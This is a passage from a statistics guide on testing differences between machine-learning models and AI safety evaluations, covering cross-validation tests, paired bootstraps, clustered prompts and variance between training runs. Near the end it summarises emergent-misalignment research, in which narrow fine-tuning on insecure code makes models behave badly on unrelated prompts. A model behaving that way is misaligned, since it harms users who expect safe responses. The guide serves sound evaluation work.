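The average s² is 2.1 and its square root is 1.45, so t = 2/1.45 = 1.38, which is not significant. If round 2 had come first, the numerator would have been 4 and t would have been 2.76, which is significant. The test's result therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the rounds.

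Alpaydın (1999) removed this arbitrariness by using all ten differences. The sum of their squares, divided by twice the sum of the five s² values, approximately follows an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom, which has a 5% threshold of 4.74. In the example, this ratio is 49/21, or 2.33, regardless of the order of the rounds. According to *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the F-test has a lower false positive rate and higher power than the original t-test.

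Both versions compare algorithms trained on half of the data, and the algorithms may rank differently when trained on all of it. The t version can also fail if error rates vary widely from one round to the next, so Dietterich advises checking those rates before relying on the result.

### Deriving the corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio kept the ordinary t-test and repaired its standard error. Suppose that J random splits each give a difference between two algorithms, that every difference has variance v, and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is

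v × (r + (1 − r)/J).

The researcher doesn't know v and has only S², the sample variance of the J differences. Whatever the splits have in common moves all the differences together and adds nothing to their spread, so S² averages v(1 − r) instead of v. Dividing one expression by the other gives the factor by which to multiply S²:

1/J + r/(1 − r).

The ordinary t-test uses 1/J alone, which is correct only when r is zero. As J grows, 1/J approaches zero but r/(1 − r) stays the same. A researcher can therefore make the ordinary standard error as small as they like by adding splits, without collecting new examples. This is why the resampled test got worse with more splits in Dietterich's simulation.

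Bootstrapping the J differences does not help. It treats them as independent, so it estimates the variance of their average as S²(J − 1)/J², slightly less than the ordinary S²/J. The effect of what the differences share cannot be estimated from the differences alone, so resampling them cannot account for it.

That leaves r, which is unknown and hard to estimate. Nadeau and Bengio substitute a guess. They suppose that the loss on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in the training set. Two splits then correlate only because some examples land in both test sets, and r equals the fraction of the data used for testing. If the test fraction is n_test/n, then r/(1 − r) is n_test/n_train, and the corrected variance is

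(1/J + n_test/n_train) × S².

The guess is too low when the choice of training data matters and the training sets overlap heavily. Two splits that each use 90% of the data for training share most of their training examples, so a few odd examples can push both results in the same direction. This is a risk with a flexible probe fitted to a small, noisy dataset. If r were really 0.3 instead of 0.1, the right factor for ten splits would be 0.53 instead of 0.21, and the corrected standard error would still need to be 1.6 times as large. The guess can also be too high, for example when each run adds a lot of independent random noise, which lowers the correlation.

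Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more cautious test, the conservative Z. It divides the data into two halves, runs the whole procedure separately on each, and takes half the squared difference between the two results as an estimate of the variance. Because the halves share no examples, the estimate is unbiased for the variance at that training set size, which is smaller than in the real analysis. Nadeau and Bengio conjecture that the variance falls as training sets grow, which would make the estimate too high and the test conservative. They average the estimate over five to ten random divisions to reduce its noise.

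### How the corrected test performed

To test the two proposals, Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 datasets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition collection of 20,000. They compared a classification tree with a handicapped nearest-neighbour classifier at a 10% significance level, using five tests: a t-test on a single split, the resampled t-test, 5×2cv, the conservative Z and the corrected resampled t-test. Since 5×2cv trains on half of the data, they made the other tests do the same, so the versions with many small test sets left 40% of the examples unused.

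The resampled t-test again rejected far too often. The two new tests and 5×2cv had false positive rates close to 10%. Of these three, 5×2cv had the lowest power, even though the other two used 60% of the data. Its numerator comes from one split, while theirs averaged 15. When Nadeau and Bengio used nine tenths of the data for training in the new tests, as a researcher normally would, the tests' false positive rates were at or slightly below the target. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

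In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the t-test on a single split had too many false positives. This seems to contradict Dietterich, who never saw the closely related McNemar's test exceed its target false positive rate. The size of the test set may explain the difference, since Dietterich tested on a third of the data and Nadeau and Bengio on half. A larger test set reduces the noise from test examples, which these tests account for, but not the noise from training, which they omit. So Dietterich's good results for McNemar's test don't apply to claims about fine-tuning recipes when a team trains one model per recipe and tests it on thousands of prompts.

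### An example with two deception probes

Suppose a team uses 10-fold cross-validation to compare two probes for detecting deception. Probe B is on average 2 percentage points more accurate than probe A, and the ten per-fold differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

| | Standard error (points) | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | 2.5 × √(1/10) = 0.79 | 2.53 | 0.03 |
| Corrected t-test | 2.5 × √(1/10 + 1/9) = 1.15 | 1.74 | 0.12 |

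The gap is significant at the 5% level under the ordinary test but not under the corrected one. However, the correction was designed for random splits, not K-fold cross-validation. Because the folds' test sets never overlap, r would be zero under Nadeau and Bengio's simplification, and the ordinary formula would be right. The real correlation comes from the shared training data, which the simplification ignores. For one round of 10-fold cross-validation, the added 1/9 is best understood as a rough allowance for that correlation.

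Dietterich's results suggest that the allowance is somewhat too large. If the corrected standard error were exactly right, the ordinary test at the 5% level would have a false positive rate of about 15%, but Dietterich found at most about 10%. A rate of 10% would mean that the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.23. Applying that factor to the example gives t = 2.05 and p = 0.07, which is still not significant but is closer to the 5% threshold than the corrected test's result. The factor is based on only three datasets.

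Repeating the 10-fold procedure ten times gives 100 differences. Suppose their average and standard deviation are still 2 and 2.5 points. The ordinary standard error falls to 0.25 and t rises to 8, which greatly overstates the certainty because the repeats use the same examples. The corrected standard error is 2.5 × √(1/100 + 1/9), or 0.87 points, about 3.5 times the ordinary one. If the correction is accurate here, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level would give a significant result for two equally good probes 57% of the time.

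The correction is easier to justify for repeated cross-validation. If the loss depends only on the test example, the correct factor for ten repetitions of 10-fold cross-validation is 0.110, and the correction uses 0.121. For a single round, the correct factor is 0.100, and the correction uses 0.211. When the team repeats the procedure, the corrected t rises from 1.74 to 2.30 and p drops from 0.12 to 0.02, although repetition removes only the noise from splitting. Most of the drop comes from this mismatch in the formula, not from the probes. A researcher should therefore choose the number of repetitions in advance.

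The degrees of freedom are also a problem, because the p value of 0.02 was calculated with 99 of them, one fewer than the number of differences, and the differences are not independent. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* reports that Bouckaert argued in 2003 for replacing the theoretical number with one found by experiment. With 9 degrees of freedom, the same t of 2.30 has a p value of 0.047.

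### When a new random split changes the verdict

Two teams using the same data, algorithms and test can still reach opposite conclusions because they split the data differently. Bouckaert (2004), in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on one dataset, with different random splits, produce the same test outcome. Bouckaert and Frank had earlier counted an experiment as replicable only if all ten runs agreed, so their measure did not distinguish between one run that differed and five.

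To estimate replicability, one runs the experiment n times and computes the share of all pairs of runs that agree. If i runs find no difference and the others do, the share is

[i(i − 1) + (n − i)(n − i − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

Replicability is 80% when ten runs split 9–1 between the two possible verdicts and 53% when they split 7–3. Its lowest possible value is 50%, because two runs would agree half the time even if each verdict were a coin toss.

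Bouckaert simulated several ways of collecting differences from splits. Most of the results are for a rank-sum test, which ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values. The power figures below come from one of three simulated settings with a real difference. The replicability figures are for the least favourable setting and have been converted from a scale on which a coin toss scores zero.

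| Differences used | Test | False positives | Power | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | rank-sum | 14.8% | 48.0% | 67% |
| One K-fold run | rank-sum | 11.0% | 45.8% | 73% |
| All folds of repeated K-fold | rank-sum | 55.2% | 88.0% | 81% |
| Sorted averages of repeated K-fold | rank-sum | 4.1% | 46.8% | 90% |
| Sorted averages of repeated K-fold | t-test | 4.5% | 51.7% | 91% |

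Using every fold of the repeated runs without a correction gave a false positive rate of 55.2%, close to the 57% calculated above for the ordinary t-test. The high power in that row is worthless, because the test also finds a difference more than half the time when there is none.

In Bouckaert's comparison, an ordinary t-test on sorted averages had the best combination of error rates and replicability. To compute these averages, one sorts the fold differences within each run from smallest to largest, then averages the smallest values across runs, the second-smallest values, and so on. Ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation give ten averages, which have about the same spread as the differences from a single run but depend much less on how the data happened to be split. This makes the test's result more stable, but it adds no information about other datasets.

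### Nested cross-validation

The tests so far compare one algorithm with another. Confidence intervals for the error of a fitted model have a similar problem, which is most severe when there are many more features than examples, as with probes on a language model's activations. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features and fitted a penalized logistic regression. The usual cross-validation intervals missed the model's true error 31% of the time, when they should have missed it 10% of the time. If the errors of the estimate are roughly normal, the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the 10% rate.

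Bates and colleagues find the right width by nested cross-validation, which has five steps.

1. Set aside one fold.
2. Run cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimate of the error.
3. Train a model on all the remaining folds and measure its error on the fold set aside.
4. Square the gap between the two figures.
5. Subtract the part of the squared gap that comes from the small size of the fold set aside, which is the sample variance of its errors divided by the number of examples in it.

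The result of the subtraction is, on average, the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate. The subtraction is valid because the held-out examples played no part in the training or the inner estimate, so their chance errors are unrelated to those of the inner estimate.

A single fold gives very little information and can even produce a negative estimate of the mean squared error. For example, if the inner estimate is 22% and a fold holds out 9 of the 90 observations, with 3 errors among them, the squared gap is 0.013 and the amount to subtract is 0.028. The method therefore averages over all folds and many random divisions of the data. It then scales the result down slightly because the inner runs used one fewer fold. In the simulation with 1,000 features, this brought the miss rate close to the intended 10%.

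To compare two probes, one can run the same steps on the per-example difference between their losses. The resulting interval is for the gap between the two fitted probes, whereas the corrected t-test tests the average gap over training sets.

With ten folds, one random division requires 10 outer fits and 90 inner fits per algorithm, so 50 divisions require 5,000 fits. That many fits is practical for a logistic regression on stored activations but not for fine-tuning a language model.

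### The Bayesian correlated t-test

*A Bayesian Approach for Comparing Cross-Validated Algorithms on Multiple Data Sets* (Corani and Benavoli, 2015) gives a way to calculate probabilities for the gap between the probes. A p value does not provide these, so a p value of 0.12 does not mean a 12% chance that the probes are equally good. The paper's model treats the fold differences as normally distributed with a common correlation r and, following Nadeau and Bengio, sets r to the test fraction. With a prior that favours no particular value of the gap, the posterior distribution (the distribution of belief about the true gap after seeing the data) is a t distribution centred on the observed average, with the corrected standard error as its scale.

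The arithmetic is therefore the same as before. For the two deception probes, the posterior is centred on 2 points, with a scale of 1.15 and 9 degrees of freedom. The probability that probe B is better on average is 94%, which is one minus half the two-sided p value of 0.12.

The posterior also gives the probability that a difference is large enough to matter, which the p value does not. Suppose the team decides that a gap of less than one point either way makes no practical difference. There is then about an 80% probability that B is better by more than a point, a 19% probability that the probes are practically equivalent, and a 1% probability that A is better by more than a point. If the team has to pick one probe, it can base the choice on these probabilities. A result of "not significant" would have been less informative and might have led the team to treat the probes as equal.

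These probabilities depend on r and on the prior. If r is higher than the test fraction, 94% is overconfident, just as the corrected p value would be too small. A flat prior treats a gap of 30 points as just as plausible beforehand as a gap of half a point, which is hard to believe about two variants of one probe. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability that B leads by more than a point falls to roughly 70%.

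### Choosing a test for a training budget

The number of times a team can afford to train each method settles most of the choice.

| Training runs per method | Suitable test | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | McNemar's test on held-out examples | the two trained models |
| 10 | 5×2cv F-test | the procedures, trained on half of the data |
| 10 | corrected t-test on one 10-fold run | the procedures, trained on 90% of the data |
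| 15 | corrected t-test on random splits | the procedures, at the chosen training size |
| 100 | corrected t-test, or a t-test on sorted averages, with ten 10-fold runs | the procedures, trained on 90% of the data |
| about 300 | conservative Z with 15 splits and 10 divisions | the procedures, at the chosen training size |
| thousands | nested cross-validation | the models fitted to the data in hand |

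With ten runs, the corrected t-test is usually the better choice for probes and small classifiers, because labelled examples are scarce and 5×2cv trains on only half of them. However, 5×2cv had an acceptable false positive rate in both sets of simulations, whereas the corrected test on a single 10-fold run uses a formula that Nadeau and Bengio derived for a different setting. If the team can do 15 runs, random splits avoid that objection with little extra computation. The conservative Z is worth its drawbacks mainly when the classifier is flexible and the data are few, because the guess for r is then most likely to be too low.

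## Reanalysis of recorded scores: paired tests and the paired bootstrap

Someone choosing between two finished models doesn't need to repeat training and can calculate the uncertainty from the recorded scores. In the invented study of 400 harmful requests, model A failed on 48 and model B on 32. Treating the results as independent samples gave a 95% interval from −0.1 to 8.1 percentage points for the difference in failure rates, which includes zero. Analyzing the same scores as pairs leads to a different conclusion.

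### Why pairing narrows the interval

The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Each request scores 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise, so Var(A) is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.1056, and Var(B) is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. The covariance is the share of requests on which both models fail, minus the share expected if their failures were unrelated. Both fail on 26 requests, or 6.5%, and the expected share is 12% × 8%, or 0.96%. The covariance is therefore 0.0554.

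| Analysis | Variance per request | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 0.1792 | 2.1 points | −0.1 to 8.1 |
| Paired | 0.1792 − 0.1108 = 0.0684 | 1.3 points | 1.4 to 6.6 |

A shorter way to compute the paired figure uses the per-request difference, which is +1 on the 22 requests where only A fails, −1 on the 6 where only B fails, and 0 on the other 372. Its variance is the share of discordant requests minus the squared gap, 0.07 − 0.0016. To get the same precision from separate sets of requests, the team would need about 1,050 for each model.

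Pairing reduces the standard error when the same requests are hard for both models. The models' average scores on each request, x_i in Miller's notation, are then correlated, but the random variation in individual responses is independent between the models, so pairing does not cancel it. If one model tended to fail where the other succeeded, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but it would still be the right one to use.

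### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's exact test uses only the 28 discordant requests, because the other 372 carry no information about which model is safer. *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (O'Connor, 2018) presents it as a binomial test on the disagreements between two classifiers. If the models are equally safe, a discordant request is as likely to be A's failure as B's, so the 28 requests behave like tosses of a fair coin. The probability of six or fewer heads in 28 tosses is 0.0019. Either model could have come out ahead, so this probability is doubled, giving p = 0.004.

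This test can't be run from two published harm rates alone. Suppose a paper reports only that A's harm rate is 12% and B's is 8% on the same 400 requests. If B's 32 failures all lie among A's 48, the discordant requests split 16 to 0 and p is 0.00003. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, they split 48 to 32 and p is about 0.09. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores (0.63 in the example) alongside the scores.

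The exact test is somewhat conservative because the number of heads must be a whole number. A common adjustment, the mid-p version, counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers p to 0.002 here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version for binary scores, based on simulations of many tests on samples of 15 to 100 items.

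### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap reaches nearly the same interval without a formula for the variance.

1. Draw 400 requests at random, with replacement, from the 400 in the study.
2. For each request drawn, take both models' recorded scores.
3. Compute the gap between the two harm rates.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

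For the example, the percentiles are about 1.5 and 6.5 points. B fails to come out ahead in roughly one redraw in a thousand.

An analyst could easily get step 2 wrong by calling a standard bootstrap function once per model and subtracting the results. This would draw one set of 400 requests for A and another for B, so the redrawn scores would no longer share their hard requests and the covariance would disappear. The redrawn gaps would then have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as in the unpaired analysis, and about 3% of them would be zero or negative.

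For a difference between two averages, the bootstrap adds little to the paired formula, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the estimator or sampling scheme is complicated. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities such as AUROC or a relative reduction. In the example, B reduces failures by one third. Resampling the requests and recomputing this reduction each time gives an interval from roughly 13% to 49%.

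Machine translation researchers adopted the method for this reason. Their usual measure, BLEU, compares short word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation, and its score for a test set is not an average of sentence scores. *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) described the paired bootstrap for BLEU and declared one system better if it scored higher in at least 95% of 1,000 redraws. To check the results, Koehn treated a system's score on 30,000 sentences as its true score and split those sentences into 100 test sets of 300. For one system, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true score in 97 of the 100 sets.

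For two systems 2 BLEU points apart, 65 of the 100 test sets gave a significant result, all in the right direction. For two systems half a point apart, 12 sets gave a correct conclusion and one gave a wrong conclusion. All nine pairs in the study truly differed, so the experiment did not measure the false positive rate for equally good systems. That rate would be about 10% under Koehn's rule, since either system could win 95% of the redraws by chance. The percentile interval in step 5 keeps it near 5% in large samples.

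Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, computed a p value from the redraws. If the two systems are equally good, the observed gap is due entirely to chance, but the redrawn gaps still centre on it instead of on zero. Their p value is therefore the share of redraws in which the gap exceeds that centre by more than the observed gap. Such a gap is more than twice the observed one, or more than eight points in the running example. When the redrawn gaps are symmetric around the observed one, this share equals the share below zero.

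They also found that similar systems reach significance with smaller gains, as the covariance term predicts. According to reading notes by UFAL (2013), a gain in word alignment would probably be significant at 0.50 points for related systems and 1.12 points for unrelated ones. Two safety methods applied to copies of the same base model are probably closer to the related case.

Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how often a borderline result favors the better system. They treated the Brown corpus, a collection of 24,000 sentences, as the whole population and drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it. In 92% of the 942 comparisons of sentence parsers with p between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that won on the test set was also better on the full collection. But when the borderline results came from one section of a *Wall Street Journal* collection, the same parser won on two other sections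 only 83% and 71% of the time, and on the Brown corpus 48% of the time. So a significant gap on one collection of jailbreak prompts is weak evidence about prompts from another source, and resampling the first collection cannot show whether the gap will carry over.

### Related prompts

Both McNemar's test and the bootstrap above assume that requests are independent. The University of Cambridge's *Statistical significance for practical experiments* states the same condition for the sign test, which is the same as McNemar's exact test once tied requests are dropped. Scores can vary more between test sets when the items in each set are related. In Koehn's data, one system's BLEU scores ranged from 21% to 37% when each test set was 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27% to 31% when the 300 sentences were spread across the whole collection, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and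 a style.

Safety prompt sets often have this structure, since rewording a request is cheaper than writing a new one. Suppose the 400 prompts are 40 requests in ten wordings each, and that the per-prompt differences between A and B have a correlation ρ of 0.3 within a request. With m prompts per cluster, the variance of the average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

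The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 1.3 to 2.5 points. The interval becomes −0.9 to 8.9, so the gap is no longer significant. Any correlation above 0.16 would make it non-significant. The 400 prompts give about as much information as 108 independent ones. McNemar's p value of 0.004 is also wrong, because the test assumes that the 28 prompts on which the methods disagree are independent. The 22 on which only A failed might come from only three or four requests.

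The relevant correlation is the one among the paired differences. If some requests are harder than others to the same degree for both models, the extra difficulty cancels within each pair, so the differences can be less correlated than either model's scores.

In practice the analyst doesn't need to know ρ. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired comparison works directly from the recorded differences. With d_ci as the difference on prompt i of cluster c, and d̄ as the average difference, it equals

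(1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ci − d̄) )² ).

For each of the 40 requests, one sums the ten deviations from the average gap and squares the total. If the deviations within a request are unrelated, they largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, the squared total is large. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 1.88. Under the design effect formula, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is not extreme.

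The bootstrap needs the same correction. Each resample draws 40 requests with replacement and keeps all ten wordings of each, with both models' scores. Drawing the 400 prompts individually would treat the wordings as independent and give 1.3 points again.

Both corrections estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test set, so they fail when it contains few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Qiu scored one model on 100 problems at a time, changing only how many templates they came from, and measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool.

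| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, redrawing whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

Templates are an extreme kind of cluster, with a correlation of about 0.74 between variants. The running example has 40 requests, which puts it between the second and third rows, where resampling whole clusters still worked reasonably well.

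With very few clusters, correcting for clustering can be worse than ignoring it. Qiu also drew 40 tasks at a time from SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the cluster bootstrap had zero coverage, because redrawing a single cluster returns the same tasks every time. Ignoring the clusters gave 83% coverage, since tasks from the same repository had a correlation of only about 0.04.

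Qiu's remedy is to take ρ from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and multiply the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated designs. It worked less well when Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of 76% for ten templates. Safety evaluations that count an attack as successful if any of several attempts succeeds use the same kind of score, so they may need their own correction.

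### Small samples and rare failures

Even with independent prompts, the usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on it is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and measured how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

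An average over all success rates understates the problem for safety tests, where failures are rare. If a model has a true harm rate of 2% and is tested on 100 prompts, the usual interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time. In 13% of samples the model has no failures, so the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 0%.

The bootstrap fails in the same way. It can only redraw recorded scores, so if every score is zero, all 10,000 averages are zero and the interval has no width, even though a model with no failures in 100 prompts can easily have a harm rate of 1% or 2%. A paired bootstrap interval also has no width when the two models have the same outcome on every prompt, because every difference is zero.

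For a single model, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the observed rate. For the Bayesian interval, a uniform prior on the harm rate is updated after S failures in N prompts to a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. With one failure in 30 prompts, the usual interval runs from −3.1% to 9.8%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 16.7% and the Bayesian interval from 0.8% to 16.7%.

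For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues use a model with three unknowns: the two success rates and the correlation between the models' results. They draw 10,000 combinations from the prior, weight each by how well it fits the data, and compute the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method for paired data had poor coverage in small samples. They found the same for clustered questions, even with Miller's clustered standard errors.

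One reason to discount part of this advantage is that the Bayesian method's average coverage is right by construction when a simulation draws its true values from the prior the method assumes. But when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with true values from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the usual intervals, and often better.

Arawjo, who compared methods partly by their worst coverage in any scenario, made a different recommendation. For paired binary data, an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price did better than the Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false positives, and was much faster. The Bayesian method also got worse above about 125 items, probably because fewer of the draws used in its weighting step fit as the amount of data increases. In the running example, only about 35 of 10,000 uniform draws would land within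 two standard errors of both harm rates. Arawjo's simulation results for the bootstrap are consistent with those of Bowyer and colleagues. On paired binary data, no bootstrap interval reached its nominal coverage, even at 100 items.

The Bonett–Price interval adds one to the count of each of the two types of discordant request, then applies the ordinary paired formula with n + 2 in place of n. The table compares it with the other methods for 400 independent requests and three possible splits of the discordant requests.

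| Method | 22 to 6 | 4 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired formula, 95% interval | 1.4 to 6.6 | 0.02 to 1.98 | no width |
| Paired bootstrap, 95% interval | 1.5 to 6.5 | 0.25 to 2.00 | no width |
| Bonett–Price, 95% interval | 1.3 to 6.6 | −0.20 to 2.19 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| McNemar's exact test, p | 0.004 | 0.125 | 1 |

The choice of method barely matters with 28 discordant prompts. With only four, all failures of A alone, the paired formula and the bootstrap both give intervals that exclude zero, even though two equally safe models would produce a split this one-sided one time in eight. A set of 400 prompts can therefore behave like a small sample when both models are fairly safe. The number of discordant prompts is a better guide to whether the simple methods are adequate than the total number of prompts.

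A Bayesian analysis of a paired comparison can use a Dirichlet distribution instead of weighted draws. This distribution describes uncertainty about several shares that add up to one. Bowyer and colleagues use it for the four cells of a classifier's table of right and wrong answers, and it also fits the four cells of the table for A and B. With a uniform prior, it gives an interval from 1.3 to 6.6 points for the difference in harm rate and a 99.9% probability that B has the lower rate on requests of this kind.

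### Hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues' method for clustered questions uses a simple hierarchical model, which gives each cluster its own success rate and assumes that these rates vary around an overall rate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute developed *HiBayES*, a general framework of this type for evaluations with several levels of nesting. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the structure as responses within items, items within tasks and tasks within broader domains, all repeated for every model tested.

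These models estimate all the levels together and use partial pooling. This moves each cluster's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the cluster has few or noisy scores. In the example with ten wordings per request and a correlation of 0.3, a request's own result would get a weight of 0.81 and the overall gap a weight of 0.19. If the gap between A and B were 20 points on one request and four points overall, the estimate for that request would be about 17. A team looking for the kinds of request on which B is worse than A would be less likely to mistake a few unlucky responses for a real weakness.

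*Knowing When to Stop* credits HiBayES with better-calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods, and hierarchical models can give usable intervals with little data. But these models still have to use the available clusters to estimate how much clusters vary. With two or three requests, the scores contain very little information about that variation, so the width of the interval depends heavily on the analyst's prior for the variation. An estimate from earlier evaluations, like the one Qiu uses to widen ordinary intervals, is a more defensible basis for that prior than a default setting.

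## Repeated training and repeated grading: variation that more prompts do not remove

Paired tests, the bootstrap and hierarchical models analyze scores that a team already has. If the team trained only one model per method, it cannot tell from those scores how much the gap between methods would change after retraining. To measure that, it has to retrain the models with a new seed and data order, generate new responses and grade them. Repeating each of these steps measures a different source of random variation.

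### The variance of a gap between two training methods

Suppose a team trains S models with each method, tests them all on the same n prompts, and samples m responses per prompt from each model. The variance of the gap between the two average harm rates is

2T/S + P/n + R/(nSm).

- T is the variance between training runs, meaning how much a model's true harm rate changes when the team retrains it with the same method. It counts twice because there are two methods.
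- P is the variance between prompts of the true difference between the methods.
- R is the variance between responses to the same prompt, added up over the two methods.

The number of prompts does not appear in the first term. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a training seed affects the answers to all the questions together, so its effect does not average out over many questions. The effects of the random draws behind the responses do average out, because the draws are independent from one question to the next.

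If runs of the same recipe differ by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, their variance T is 9. With one run per method, the standard error is at least √18, or 4.2 points, however many prompts the team uses. Five runs per method reduce that minimum to √(18/5), or 1.9 points, and the MDE is about 6. With those ten runs in total, the team would still miss a true four-point gap about half the time.

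The next table adds the other two terms. In the running example with 400 requests, the per-request differences had a variance of 0.0684. For the table, we assume that half of this variance comes from prompts and half from responses.

| Runs per method | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Graded responses per method | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 4.4 |
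| 1 | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 1 | 400 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 1 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 400 | 1 | 8,000 | 1.3 |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely helps a study with one run per method. Spreading the original 400 responses over five models helps much more and requires no extra grading.

The formula assumes that both methods vary equally between runs, that runs are independent, and that prompts are unrelated. It also assumes that an unlucky run raises the harm rate by the same amount on every prompt. In practice, each retrained model may do badly on different prompts, which would add a term that shrinks as n and S grow. The formula also leaves out systematic grader error. For a system prompt, T is zero.

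### How much training runs vary

Researchers in other parts of machine learning measured this variation before safety researchers did. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied five tasks, including image and text classification, and trained 200 times for each source of randomness while holding the others fixed. Redrawing the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and changing the order of the training examples had a similar effect to changing the weights. Redrawing the data also changed the test examples, which seemed to account for most of its variance, so that figure includes part of P as well as T.

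They also simulated comparisons to see how often each decision rule goes wrong. Comparing a single run of each algorithm gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues ran each of five reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, 100 times on 26 Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, 2021). Most published scores on that benchmark came from three or five runs. Some were far above or below the algorithm's average, and one published ranking of two algorithms was probably reversed. A precise median score would have required 50 to 100 runs. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs, and in an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) they became accurate only at about 20 runs. With five runs per method, a t interval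 is therefore safer than a bootstrap over runs.

There is less evidence from safety fine-tuning. The best-documented case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. A grader scored 720 completions per model for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The secure-code version scored significantly higher than the insecure-code version under both seeds for two of the 12 models, under only one seed for three, and under neither for seven.

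Counting significant seeds makes the results look less consistent than they are. Llama 3.1 70B had gaps of 0.99 and 2.06, and only the larger was significant, while Qwen3-235B, with gaps of 1.02 and 1.21, counted as consistent. The gap sizes are more informative, and Schreiber and Goldstein published them for five models. The differences between seeds imply that a gap from one pair of runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with an average gap of 1.8. This estimate of √(2T) is rough because it comes from five pairs, includes some response noise, and covers only models that showed an effect at least once. Variation of that size would not hide DeepSeek-V3.1's gaps of 3.06 and 4.42, but it could easily hide or create a gap of one point.

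Changing only the seed probably understates T for someone who will use a recipe on their own data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. T also depends on the benchmark, so a team can't assume that a value from one benchmark holds for another. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, while on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fewer did.

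### How much responses vary

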